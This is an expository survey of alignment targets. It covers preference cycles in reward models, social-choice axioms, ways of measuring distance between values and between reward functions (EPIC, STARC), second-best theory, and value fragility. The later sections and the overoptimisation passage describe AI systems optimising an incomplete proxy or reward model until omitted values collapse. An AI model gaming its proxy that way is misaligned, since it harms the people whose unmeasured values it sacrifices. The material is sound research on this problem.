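A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't represent a majority cycle. If two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c and two thirds prefer c to a, the Bradley–Terry formula requires each option's score to exceed the next one's by log 2. The three differences would then add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle always add up to 0. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison.

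Nash learning keeps the comparisons instead of turning them into scores. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, at least half the time against those of any other policy. If one response beats every other, the policy always gives that response. For the cycle above, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time, so the shared target is a lottery rather than a point.

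Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the number of dimensions affects whether cycles appear. A reward model first converts each response to an embedding, and responses with the same embedding must get the same score. A coarse embedding can hide a cycle by merging two of its responses, but the model then can't learn which of those two responses people prefer. A more detailed embedding separates them and exposes the cycle. In tests on data including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Extra dimensions help a map fit each person's ranking, but they can make it harder for one score to represent everybody.

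It is unclear how often such cycles matter. Dong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that cycles become almost certain in large enough problems, but a cycle among poor responses is harmless if one good response beats them all. They also cite a result that standard training does respect majorities if a single person labels each pair of responses, so the way developers collect labels matters too.

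### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

A reward model's scores also have to generalise to new responses, so developers can't set each one freely. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, and assumed each person's preferences have this form too. They proved that standard training can then rank one response above another that everyone prefers to it.

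In their example, responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of people weight the features by (1, 1) and rank the responses a, b, c, while the rest weight them by (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a. The best-fitting reward uses only the first feature. Now suppose we add a near-copy of each response, with the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups slightly prefer this copy to c, scoring it 0.01 and c 0. But the large disagreements between the groups determine the trained reward's weights, and this small shared preference has almost no influence. The reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below c.

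More flexible rewards can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. They suggest treating the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a few principles agree about a pair of responses more often than a large crowd does. With these principles as voters, one response could be more helpful and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward. For weighted sums, they show that the failure disappears under suitable assumptions if the training comparisons cover all directions evenly and the distance between responses is the same in every pair. Ge and colleagues instead propose a voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and follows the majority's ranking when a weighted sum can reproduce it.

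### A shared target from strengths of preference

If we know how strongly people care as well as what they prefer, cycles no longer prevent us from finding a shared target. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that each person n values features by a list of weights θₙ. They describe a deployed model by its impact ψ, a list showing how much more of each feature its choices produce on average than a coin toss would. Person n's welfare is then

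$$\theta_n \cdot \psi$$

With finitely many kinds of choice to make, the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Total welfare is also a weighted sum, with weights equal to the sum of people's individual weights. The best model for the group is therefore the point of the polytope furthest in the direction of those combined weights, which linear optimisation can find. This target always exists, although sometimes several points tie. Unlike an ideal point, it depends on what the model can achieve, because people in this framework always want more of a feature they like.

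The total is meaningful only if everyone's weights are on the same scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate the weights from people's choices, so someone who chooses inconsistently appears to care less, whether they are indifferent or just careless.

They also give standard training a simple interpretation. If a model chooses with the probabilities that the fitted formula predicts, its average impact is the same as if it picked a random labeller for each question and followed that person's answer. In the limit where labellers always answer consistently, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, so training regains the protection that the median has on a line. But the welfare loss can be unlimited in theory. If most people slightly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other, following random individuals usually selects the majority's option and badly hurts the minority.

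Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. They generally didn't find it, and following random individuals lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. This supports the utilitarian defence of standard training, at least where people's preferences fit a weighted sum of the chosen features.

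A model that produces high average welfare can still leave some people badly off. Among 2,387 people who compared language model responses, some were worse off than if the model had chosen at random, both under standard training and under the model with the highest total welfare. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. When Wojtowicz and colleagues raised the minimum, average welfare fell. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people, so choosing the minimum means deciding how much welfare everyone else should give up for them.

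## How can the distance between an AI's values and a target be measured?

A developer could measure how far an AI system is from a chosen target by scoring both on a list of values, comparing how they respond to the same situations, or comparing the reward functions they maximise. A system can be close to its target on one of these measures and far from it on another.

### Distance between value profiles

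A value profile is a list of scores, one for each value. The ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, which *Value FULCRA* used as dimensions, include security, benevolence, power and self-direction. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, used them to measure how far language models' advice departs from the values the models state. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, a model rated whether a good answer should encourage each value (+1), discourage it (−1) or stay neutral (0). It then wrote an answer, and a pair of other language models scored the values in that answer. If vₖ is the stated score for value k and aₖ is the answer's score, the distance is

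$$D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{10}|v_k-a_k|$$

This is city-block distance divided by the largest value it can take, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model's stated position is to encourage self-direction, benevolence and security, and to stay neutral on the rest. Its answer encourages security, discourages self-direction and doesn't address benevolence, which counts as neutral. The differences are 0, 2 and 1, so the distance is 3/20, or 0.15. An answer that addressed no values would also be at 0.15, because it would differ from the stated position by 1 on each of the three. Under this formula, then, opposing one stated value and ignoring another is no worse than ignoring all three.

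GPT-4o's average distance was 0.169 when it answered directly and 0.179 when it first reasoned in four stages. The difference amounts to one extra step on one value in every five answers. Rakshit and colleagues also compared four models on 500 of the requests by scoring how well the labels matched. All four models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, while random labels score about 0.30. Reasoning before answering lowered the score by about 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini-3-Flash.

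Some of the measured distance may be scoring error. The automated judge's agreement with human annotators was about 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two humans reached 0.75 to 0.81 with each other. These errors don't cancel out, because when an answer matches the stated profile exactly, any mistake by the judge can only increase the distance.

The target in this study is the model's own statement, so a model that stated cruel values and acted on them would be at distance 0. To measure alignment with a person or a group, a developer would replace v with that person's or group's profile.

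Cosine similarity compares the directions of two profiles instead of their positions:

$$\cos(v,a)=\frac{v\cdot a}{\|v\|\,\|a\|}$$

Suppose the target scores 4 on benevolence and 2 on power, one system scores 2 and 1, and another scores 4 and 3. The second system is closer to the target by city-block distance (1 versus 3). The first is closer by cosine similarity (1 versus 0.98), because it also scores benevolence twice as high as power. Cosine similarity suits a developer who cares only about relative priorities, but two systems with the same priorities get the same score even if one holds its values strongly and the other barely holds them.

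### Using the circle of values

City-block distance treats the ten values as unrelated. If the target encourages only benevolence, a system that encourages only universalism and a system that encourages only power are both at distance 0.1 from it. In Schwartz's theory, however, the values form a circle. Universalism is next to benevolence and compatible with it, while power is on the opposite side and conflicts with it.

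We could make the distance reflect the values' positions on the circle by using off-diagonal weights, as in the example of the author who wanted more candour from kinder reviewers. Suppose 20 values are spaced 18 degrees apart, and the weight for each pair is the cosine of the angle between them. Replacing a value with its neighbour then moves a profile by 0.31, and replacing it with its opposite moves the profile by 2. But opposite values cancel out, so a profile in which every value is encouraged equally is at distance zero from one in which none is encouraged.

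This remedy also assumes that the circle describes language models. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* using steering vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity. Adding the vector for a value while the model runs makes its output express more of that value. They built vectors for 20 values, calculated the cosine between each pair, and compared the results with the cosines the circle predicts.

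The method that best matched the theory averages the differences in a model's internal activity between contrasting examples. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, it gave a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theory. The correlation fell to 0.33 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Other methods, which choose a vector for its effect on the output, steered the model about as well, but their correlations in the base version were only 0.03 to 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance.

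Vectors that change a model's behaviour to a similar degree can therefore imply very different distances between its values. The vectors also show only how the values relate to one another. A model could represent power and benevolence as opposites, as the theory predicts, and favour either one.

### Distance between patterns of response

A developer can avoid choosing a list of values by comparing what two agents do. Kenneth Halpern (2021), in *Social choice using moral metrics*, treats a moral system as a black box that gives each response to a situation with some probability. Measuring the distance between two such systems requires a metric on responses and a probability distribution P over situations. The first tells us how far apart the agents' responses are in each situation, and the second lets us average across situations:

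$$D(f,g)=\sum_s P(s)\,d\big(f(s),g(s)\big)$$

Here f(s) and g(s) are the two agents' patterns of response to situation s, and d is the distance between those patterns.

Suppose some users ask a chatbot for comments on a cover letter and others ask about safe doses of a drug. We rate how much warning each answer contains from 0 to 10, and define the distance between two answers as the difference between their ratings.

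| | Cover letter | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 8 |
| Agent A | 1 | 2 |
| Agent B | 5 | 9 |

Agent A is 1 point from the target on cover letters and 6 on doses. Agent B is 3 points away on cover letters and 1 on doses. If 90 percent of requests are about cover letters and the rest are about doses, A is nearer, with an average distance of 1.5 against B's 2.8. But a developer might decide that an error about doses matters nine times as much as one about cover letters. The two situations then get equal weight, and B is nearer, with an average of 2 against A's 3.5. A is nearer only when cover letters get more than 5/7 of the weight, or about 71 percent.

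Halpern lets P represent how often a situation occurs, how important it is, or a mixture of both. The formula is the same in each case, so readers can't tell from a published distance which one the researcher chose.

When an agent's answers vary, measuring its distance from a target requires a distance between probability distributions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance to measure how much a language model's answers to moral dilemmas, given on a scale from 1 to 7, shift under pressure. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average number of scale points that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one model always answers 4 and another answers 1 half the time and 7 half the time, their average answers are the same, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 3.

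A measure of the distance between responses has to reflect what they mean. Halpern rejects edit distance, which counts the letters one would have to change, because it doesn't capture meaning. To use our own example, "take the tablets" and "don't take the tablets" are close in edit distance but give opposite instructions. Halpern also suggests measuring the distance between the moral system a person claims to have and the one their behaviour exhibits, and calls this gap a form of hypocrisy. Rakshit and colleagues measure this kind of distance by comparing stated values with answers.

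Halpern assumes that an agent's long-run pattern of responses doesn't depend on its starting state. That is doubtful for language models because, according to *Do LLMs Have Values?*, their values shift with context. A distance measured in one context may not hold in another.

Even a stable agent can match the target in every sampled situation and fail elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. While A is available, the agent chooses it and seems perfectly aligned. If A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the outcome the user ranks last.

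### Why raw differences between rewards mislead

Comparing reward functions can reveal this error before A disappears. Suppose the user's true rewards for A, B and C are (2, 1, 0), and the learned rewards are (2, 0, 1). The straight-line distance between these lists is 1.41. Multiplying the true rewards by 100 changes no choices, but the new list is 221 away from the original. The lists (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) are only 0.03 apart but lead to opposite choices.

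Rewards for a series of actions can also differ in a second harmless way. In reinforcement learning, a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the total reward it collects on average, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and changes the reward to

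$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a robot can get from the start to the exit through a hall or a kitchen. The potentials are 4 at the start, 8 in the hall, 2 in the kitchen and 0 at the exit. Through the hall, shaping adds 0 on the first step and −8 on the second, which discounting halves to −4. Through the kitchen, it adds −3 and then −2, which discounting halves to −1. Both routes therefore lose 4 in total, which is the potential of the start. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from any given starting state, so it can't change which policy is best.

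When a chatbot gives a single response to a prompt, shaping adds the same constant to the scores of all responses to that prompt, and Bradley–Terry training can't determine that constant. Two reward models trained on identical choices could therefore assign very different scores and still rank the responses to each prompt the same way.

### EPIC and STARC

Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, removes both kinds of harmless difference. To remove shaping, it replaces each reward with

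$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 1, and since the formula subtracts that average, the two effects cancel. The term for leaving s′ cancels its potential in the same way.

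EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect. For a one-step choice among A, B and C with equal weights, the learned rewards (2, 0, 1) have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ones and an EPIC distance of 0.5. The rescaled rewards are at distance 0, and the reversed rewards (0, 1, 2) are at distance 1. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning that it meets every requirement for a metric except that different reward functions can be at distance 0.

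Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits regret, the true reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. If π\_A and π\_B are the best policies for rewards R\_A and R\_B, and G is the return measured by R\_A, then

$$G(\pi_A)-G(\pi_B)\le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

K is larger when the coverage distribution gives little weight to steps that these policies take. The bound applies even in environments that work differently from the one used in training, but it can be very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. If γ is 0.99, the multiplier 16K/(1 − γ) is then 64 million.

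*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-wrote, objects that this bound compares regret with the size of the rewards instead of with how much the agent's choices can change its reward. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 points whatever it does and up to 1 more for choosing well. Losing that point is tiny compared with 1,000, but it is all that the agent's choices could affect.

STARC is a family of distances computed in three steps. The first removes shaping and another harmless difference that EPIC leaves in place, which is how an action's reward is split among its possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewarding them with 10 and 0 is equivalent to rewarding each with 5, because the action's average reward is the same. One way to do this is to replace each reward with the amount by which the action does better on average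 than a fixed reference policy. The second step divides the result by its overall size, and the third measures the distance between the two resulting reward functions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a given environment with finitely many states and actions, every STARC distance d has positive constants L and U such that

$$L\,d(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;\max\frac{J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)}{\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)}\;\le\;U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

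where J₁ is the return under R₁, which must rank some policies above others. The first maximum covers every pair of policies for which R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. The middle term is thus the largest share of the available true reward that an agent could lose by making a change that R₂ approves of.

In the example, an agent might start by choosing A and B half the time each and switch to always choosing C. Its learned reward stays at 1, but its true reward falls from 1.5 to 0, a drop equal to 75 percent of the range from 0 to 2. No change that does not lower the learned reward causes a larger drop in true reward. An agent that fully optimised the learned reward would always choose A and lose no true reward, so a test of the finished agent would miss the danger.

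This theorem is the best support so far for the target claim because it links the distance between an AI system's goals and a target to what the system could do wrong. A STARC distance is zero only if the two reward functions rank all policies identically. Any other pseudometric with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors, but those factors matter when we compare two systems. If U is three times L, the bounds allow a reward function at distance 0.2 to have a larger worst-case loss than one at 0.3.

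The geometry also differs from that of an ideal point on a map because the target is a direction, with no location at which to stop. Dividing by size leaves only the direction of a reward function, and STARC distances are equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between two directions.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a standard version of STARC correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a method from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that accounts for which steps are possible. STARC was harder to estimate in a simulated robot arm with continuous movements. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the order was right, but sampling noise had inflated the smallest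 distance. Judging errors can have the same effect in a value profile.

### Incomplete data and language models

EPIC needs rewards for many steps that an agent may never take. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 pairs of a starting square and a destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested EPIC with missing rewards, using reward functions that differed only by shaping, so EPIC's adjustment should have made them identical. It did so with complete data, but with about a third of the steps missing, one adjusted reward had a standard deviation of 2.84 across 1,000 simulations. With 77 percent missing, the standard deviation rose to 7.36.

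Their replacement, SRRD, averages over consecutive steps in the data and adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. It did better than EPIC and DARD when data were sparse, and it has an upper bound on regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues didn't pursue STARC because its best versions require estimates of each state's long-term value, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses EPIC to compare learned rewards with the true ones in simulated robots.

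*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares reward models for language models. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller models to imitate it. They standardised the scores and measured the distance between their distributions with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. They then trained a language model on the small reward model's scores, collected new comparisons of its answers, and repeated the process for four rounds.

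The small reward model came closer to the large one over the rounds, though the gains shrank. But within every round, the distance grew again once training had moved the language model far from its starting point, because the language model was then producing answers unlike those the small reward model had learned from. A distance measured before training can therefore underestimate how far the trained system will be from the target.

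Scale also matters more for language models than EPIC and STARC allow for. Standard training penalises drift from the original model, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Two reward models that differ only in scale can therefore produce different chatbots, even though both metrics put them at distance 0.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models rank responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' scores differed strikingly in scale and range, but comparing only rankings avoids this problem. The paper uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two models rank the same way minus the share they rank oppositely. For the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B, τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3.

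A harder problem is that nobody has the true reward function for human values. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances like EPIC when a dataset contains true rewards, as a benchmark can. When true rewards are unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for clusters of similar reward models, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. But *Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* found that reward models seem to inherit biases from the language models they are built on, so several reward models could be close together because they share a mistake.

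### Choices behind the number

The list of values affects a profile distance even when every value has equal weight. Schwartz's original list has ten values, one of which is universalism. *Steering Geometry* lists 20 and divides universalism into four, including tolerance and concern for nature, but keeps stimulation as one. The change doubles universalism's share of the total weight from 10 to 20 percent and halves stimulation's to 5 percent. A system that falls short on universalism would seem to have moved away from its target, although its behaviour was the same.

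Measuring distance between patterns of response involves a hidden choice of which situations to sample and how much each one counts. Reward distances depend on a similar choice, the coverage distribution. If A gets 80 percent of the weight in the earlier example and B and C get 10 percent each, the EPIC distance between the true and learned rewards falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The learned ranking still has B and C in the wrong order, but the distance is smaller because B and C now have less weight.

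The researcher must also decide how to combine the errors into a single distance. When Skalse and colleagues kept EPIC's adjustment for shaping but replaced its straight-line measures with ones based on the largest difference, the correlation with regret fell from 0.778 to 0.052. Inferring weights from behaviour, as Bontempi's method does, would reduce the researcher's discretion, but it would build the agent's existing trade-offs into the measure used to judge it.

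## Does being closer to the ideal mean being better?

Economists have known since the 1950s that an option can be closer to the ideal and still be worse. Yet developers who reduce the measured distance between an AI system and its target usually assume that the system has improved, and governments often assume the same about reforms that bring a country closer to an ideal society.

### The theory of the second best

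Suppose a country's ideal mental health policy is to close its old psychiatric hospitals and open community clinics. If it only closes the hospitals, patients have nowhere to go. If it only opens the clinics, hospitals and clinics compete for too few nurses.

| Hospitals closed | Clinics opened | Reforms missing | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 3 |
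| Yes | Yes | 0 | 10 |

Either reform alone brings the country closer to the ideal but makes it worse off, so a government that makes one change at a time, and only when the change helps, will make neither reform.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theorem about such cases in 1956. Economists already knew that, under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets are efficient, in the sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if one sector can't meet the conditions for efficiency, meeting them in the other sectors may no longer be best. Governments therefore can't assume that bringing a market closer to perfect competition will help. For example, a monopoly that sells a polluting product keeps its price high and its output low, which limits the pollution. If the government can't tax the pollution, breaking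 up the monopoly may do more harm than good.

Wiens (2019) points out in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theorem applies to maximisation in general, not just to economics. Suppose value depends on x and z, the ideal is (x\*, z\*), and z cannot reach z\*. The best available x may not be x\*, and the best available z may not be the one nearest z\*. For example, the author whose ideal was 6 for both candour and kindness wanted a candour of only 4 from a reviewer whose kindness was 2. This happens even though small changes in the comments make only small differences to their value.

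The theorem shows that the second-best option may differ from the ideal in every respect, not that it must. In *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, Hammerton and Patra criticise philosophers who think it shows that the option must. They also note that the theorem doesn't apply when each feature contributes to value separately. If a doctor prescribes a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, and the pharmacy has run out of the drops, the patient should still use the rub. But if one pill treats a heart condition and another relieves the first pill's debilitating side effects, taking only one may be a bad idea.

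Sudden jumps in value cause a different problem. Hammerton and Patra imagine a government that adds $1,000 to a person's retirement fund if the person pays in at least $1,000. Someone who can afford only $900 gets very close to the ideal contribution but receives nothing from the government.

Economists disagree about what governments should do when they know too little to work out the second-best policy. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, in quite general circumstances, they should meet the ideal conditions wherever they can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this because the effect of any one policy change depends on the context.

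In the hospital example, we can correct the distance by adding an interaction between the two reforms. We score each reform as 0 or 1 and use a weighted distance with diagonal weights of 7 for hospitals and 8 for clinics and an off-diagonal weight of −5. The squared distances from the ideal are then 5 for no reform, 8 for closing the hospitals alone and 7 for opening the clinics alone, which match how far each option falls short of 10. But we could choose these weights only because we already knew how good each combination was.

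### Does knowing the ideal help us rank the rest?

Sen (2008) argues in *The Idea of Justice* that knowing what a perfectly just society looks like is neither necessary nor sufficient for telling which of two imperfect societies is more just. It isn't necessary because we can compare two things directly. We can judge a Picasso against a Dalí without any idea of the perfect picture, and knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. We can also see that the United States would be more just if the 40 million people who then lacked health insurance had it, even if all its other problems remained.

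Sen also considers whether we could rank societies by their distance from the perfect one, and gives three reasons why a description of the ideal isn't enough to measure that distance. Societies can depart from the ideal in different areas, such as liberty and the distribution of income. Each area has many dimensions, since there are many liberties and many ways to violate them. We also need weights to compare one violation with another.

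An option that is clearly closer to the ideal can still be worse. Wiens quotes an example from Sen's 2009 book *The Idea of Justice*, in which a person prefers red wine to white but would rather drink either than a mixture of the two. The mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is, but this person likes it least.

In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, Valentini defends John Rawls, Sen's main target. Rawls's principles require equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then that any economic inequalities benefit the worst off as much as possible. A society that violates basic liberties is therefore less just than one that respects them, however unequal the second society's incomes are. So a theory of perfect justice can support some comparisons, but they come from its priority rules rather than from how closely a society resembles the ideal.

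Valentini also argues that Rawls's principles don't require the same institutions in every society. Affirmative action may promote fair opportunity in a society with widespread racial prejudice but violate it in a society without prejudice. A prejudiced society that copied the institutions of an unprejudiced one might therefore become less just. This answers Sen's complaint that Rawls cares only about perfect institutions, and it is also another reason not to judge a society by how closely its institutions resemble the ideal ones.

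Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, accepts for the sake of argument that comparisons are all we need to make choices. But a theory of justice has to produce those comparisons, and he argues that convictions such as "slavery is unjust" are an important resource for this. These convictions assume a boundary between just and unjust, which a purely comparative theory lacks. Estlund suggests that justice might be like purity, which has a natural upper limit. On this view, a society's distance from full justice is the amount of injustice in it, so being closer is always better. But this distance measures lost value, so two societies with very different institutions could be equally far from full justice.

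An ideal may also be useful as a goal. The philosopher John Simmons replied to Sen that we need to know where the highest peak is so that we don't get stuck on a lower one (recounted in Wiens 2017, *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*). The hospital example supports Simmons. A government that compared only single reforms would stay at a value of 5, while one that knew the ideal could carry out both reforms together. *Assessing Ideal Theories* likewise finds that the theory of the second best doesn't rule out ideals as targets for reform.

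### Justice on a rugged landscape

In a reply to critics of his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus describes a model that treats similarity to the ideal and degree of justice as separate measures. He illustrates it with an example from the social scientist Scott Page, in which a society handles each area of decision-making through markets, a bureaucracy or democratic votes. With ten areas, there are 59,049 possible societies.

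Gaus's four areas are public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. One kind of market socialist might consider DMDD ideal, with a market for private goods and votes on everything else. Suppose the present society is BMMM, where a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle the rest. The table gives Gaus's illustrative justice scores and each society's distance from the ideal, which is the number of areas in which the two differ.

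| Society | Areas that differ from the ideal | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| BMMM (present) | 3 | 50 |
| DMMM | 2 | 40 |
| BMBM | 3 | 60 |
| DMDD (ideal) | 0 | 100 |

Moving to DMMM brings society closer to the ideal, but it could reduce justice, because markets would still make some people very rich, and those people might control the votes on public goods. Moving to BMBM, where a bureaucracy sets incomes, could increase justice without bringing society any closer to the ideal. Reformers then face what Gaus calls "The Choice" between improving justice now and moving towards the ideal.

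Gaus uses the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed to study how genes affect an organism's fitness, to describe how often this happens. The model has N features, and the contribution of each depends on K others. If K is 0, the landscape has one peak, and we can reach it by improving one feature at a time. If K is N − 1, changing a single feature produces a value unrelated to the old one. In that case, with ten on-or-off features, each combination has ten neighbours and a one in eleven chance of being better than all of them. About 93 of the 1,024 combinations are peaks where step-by-step reform would stop, and only one of these is the highest.

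According to Wiens, the model implies that we need an ideal to guide us only when the landscape is moderately rugged. If there is only one peak, we can just keep climbing. On a maximally rugged landscape, rough estimates of how just each society would be are useless, because even neighbouring societies can differ wildly. On a moderately rugged one, it helps to know where the highest peak is, but Gaus doubts that we can know this. Our social science is based on societies like our own, so we can't reliably predict how a very different one would work.

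The conflict also depends on how we measure similarity. Gaus acknowledges that someone might instead arrange the societies in the order DMMM, BMMM, BMBM, DMBM, DMDD. In that order, moving from BMMM to BMBM both increases justice and brings society closer to the ideal, so reformers no longer face The Choice. A landscape can be rugged under one metric and smooth under another, even if everyone agrees on how just each society is.

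Wiens objects that Gaus's model assumes each society has a justice score, although working out the scores is the difficult part of a theory of justice. Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, argues that no contemporary theory of justice has the structure Gaus describes. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick come closest, but Stone thinks they judge societies only by their distance from the ideal and have no separate measure of justice. If so, The Choice can't arise for them. But Stone's objection is about whether Gaus describes these theories correctly, and it doesn't show that a society closer to the ideal must be better.

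### Is value fragile?

In these examples, the distance is between outcomes. Aligning an AI system adds another problem, because a system whose goals are close to the right ones may still produce an outcome far from ideal.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, that human value has several dimensions and that losing one of them could make the future almost worthless. In one of his examples, an AI system that shares every human value except our dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He claims that more than one dimension is this important, but not that all of them are.

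*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an omission does this much damage. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot pursues a proxy for the person's goal that includes only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

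Their main example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. Its proxy is revenue plus engagement, since these are easier to measure.

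As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises at first and could reach its maximum of 20, when every attribute is at 5. But the proxy can still increase from there, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of diversity or well-being. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start. A developer who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy was working.

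Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss can be unlimited. If, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, then optimising any incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set isn't closed and bounded for some level, some incomplete proxies need not do this.

For example, suppose the four attributes start at 0, utility is again their sum, and the resource limit is

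$$e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+e^{s_4}\le 4$$

so that each further unit of an attribute costs more than the last. The starting point is already the best possible state. A robot that cares only about s₁ and s₂ can raise each of them to at most 0.69, but to do so it pushes s₃ and s₄ as low as they can go. If the minimum is −10, utility falls to −18.6, and a lower minimum makes the loss larger. If the attributes instead traded one for one, the robot could take resources from s₃ and s₄ without changing the total.

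### Do small errors cost little?

Giving a value slightly the wrong weight is very different from leaving it out. In the next table, the resource limit is the same and the robot maximises a weighted sum of all four attributes. The correct weights are all 1, and the minimum is −10.

| Weight on s₁ and s₂ | Weight on s₃ and s₄ | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.02 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.08 |
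| 1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −18.6 |

Errors of 10 percent reduce utility by almost nothing. Doubling them quadruples the loss, but the loss is still small because utility is nearly flat around its peak. This is the strongest argument that we don't need to get an AI system's values exactly right. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard training loses only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, at least on the choices they studied, which also supports this view.

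The bottom two rows show why the distance between weights is still a poor guide. In straight-line distance, the weights (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1) are only 0.14 from (1, 1, 0, 0) and 1.27 from the correct weights, but they lead to a much better result than (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves two values out. Even a small weight on a value stops the robot from sacrificing it completely.

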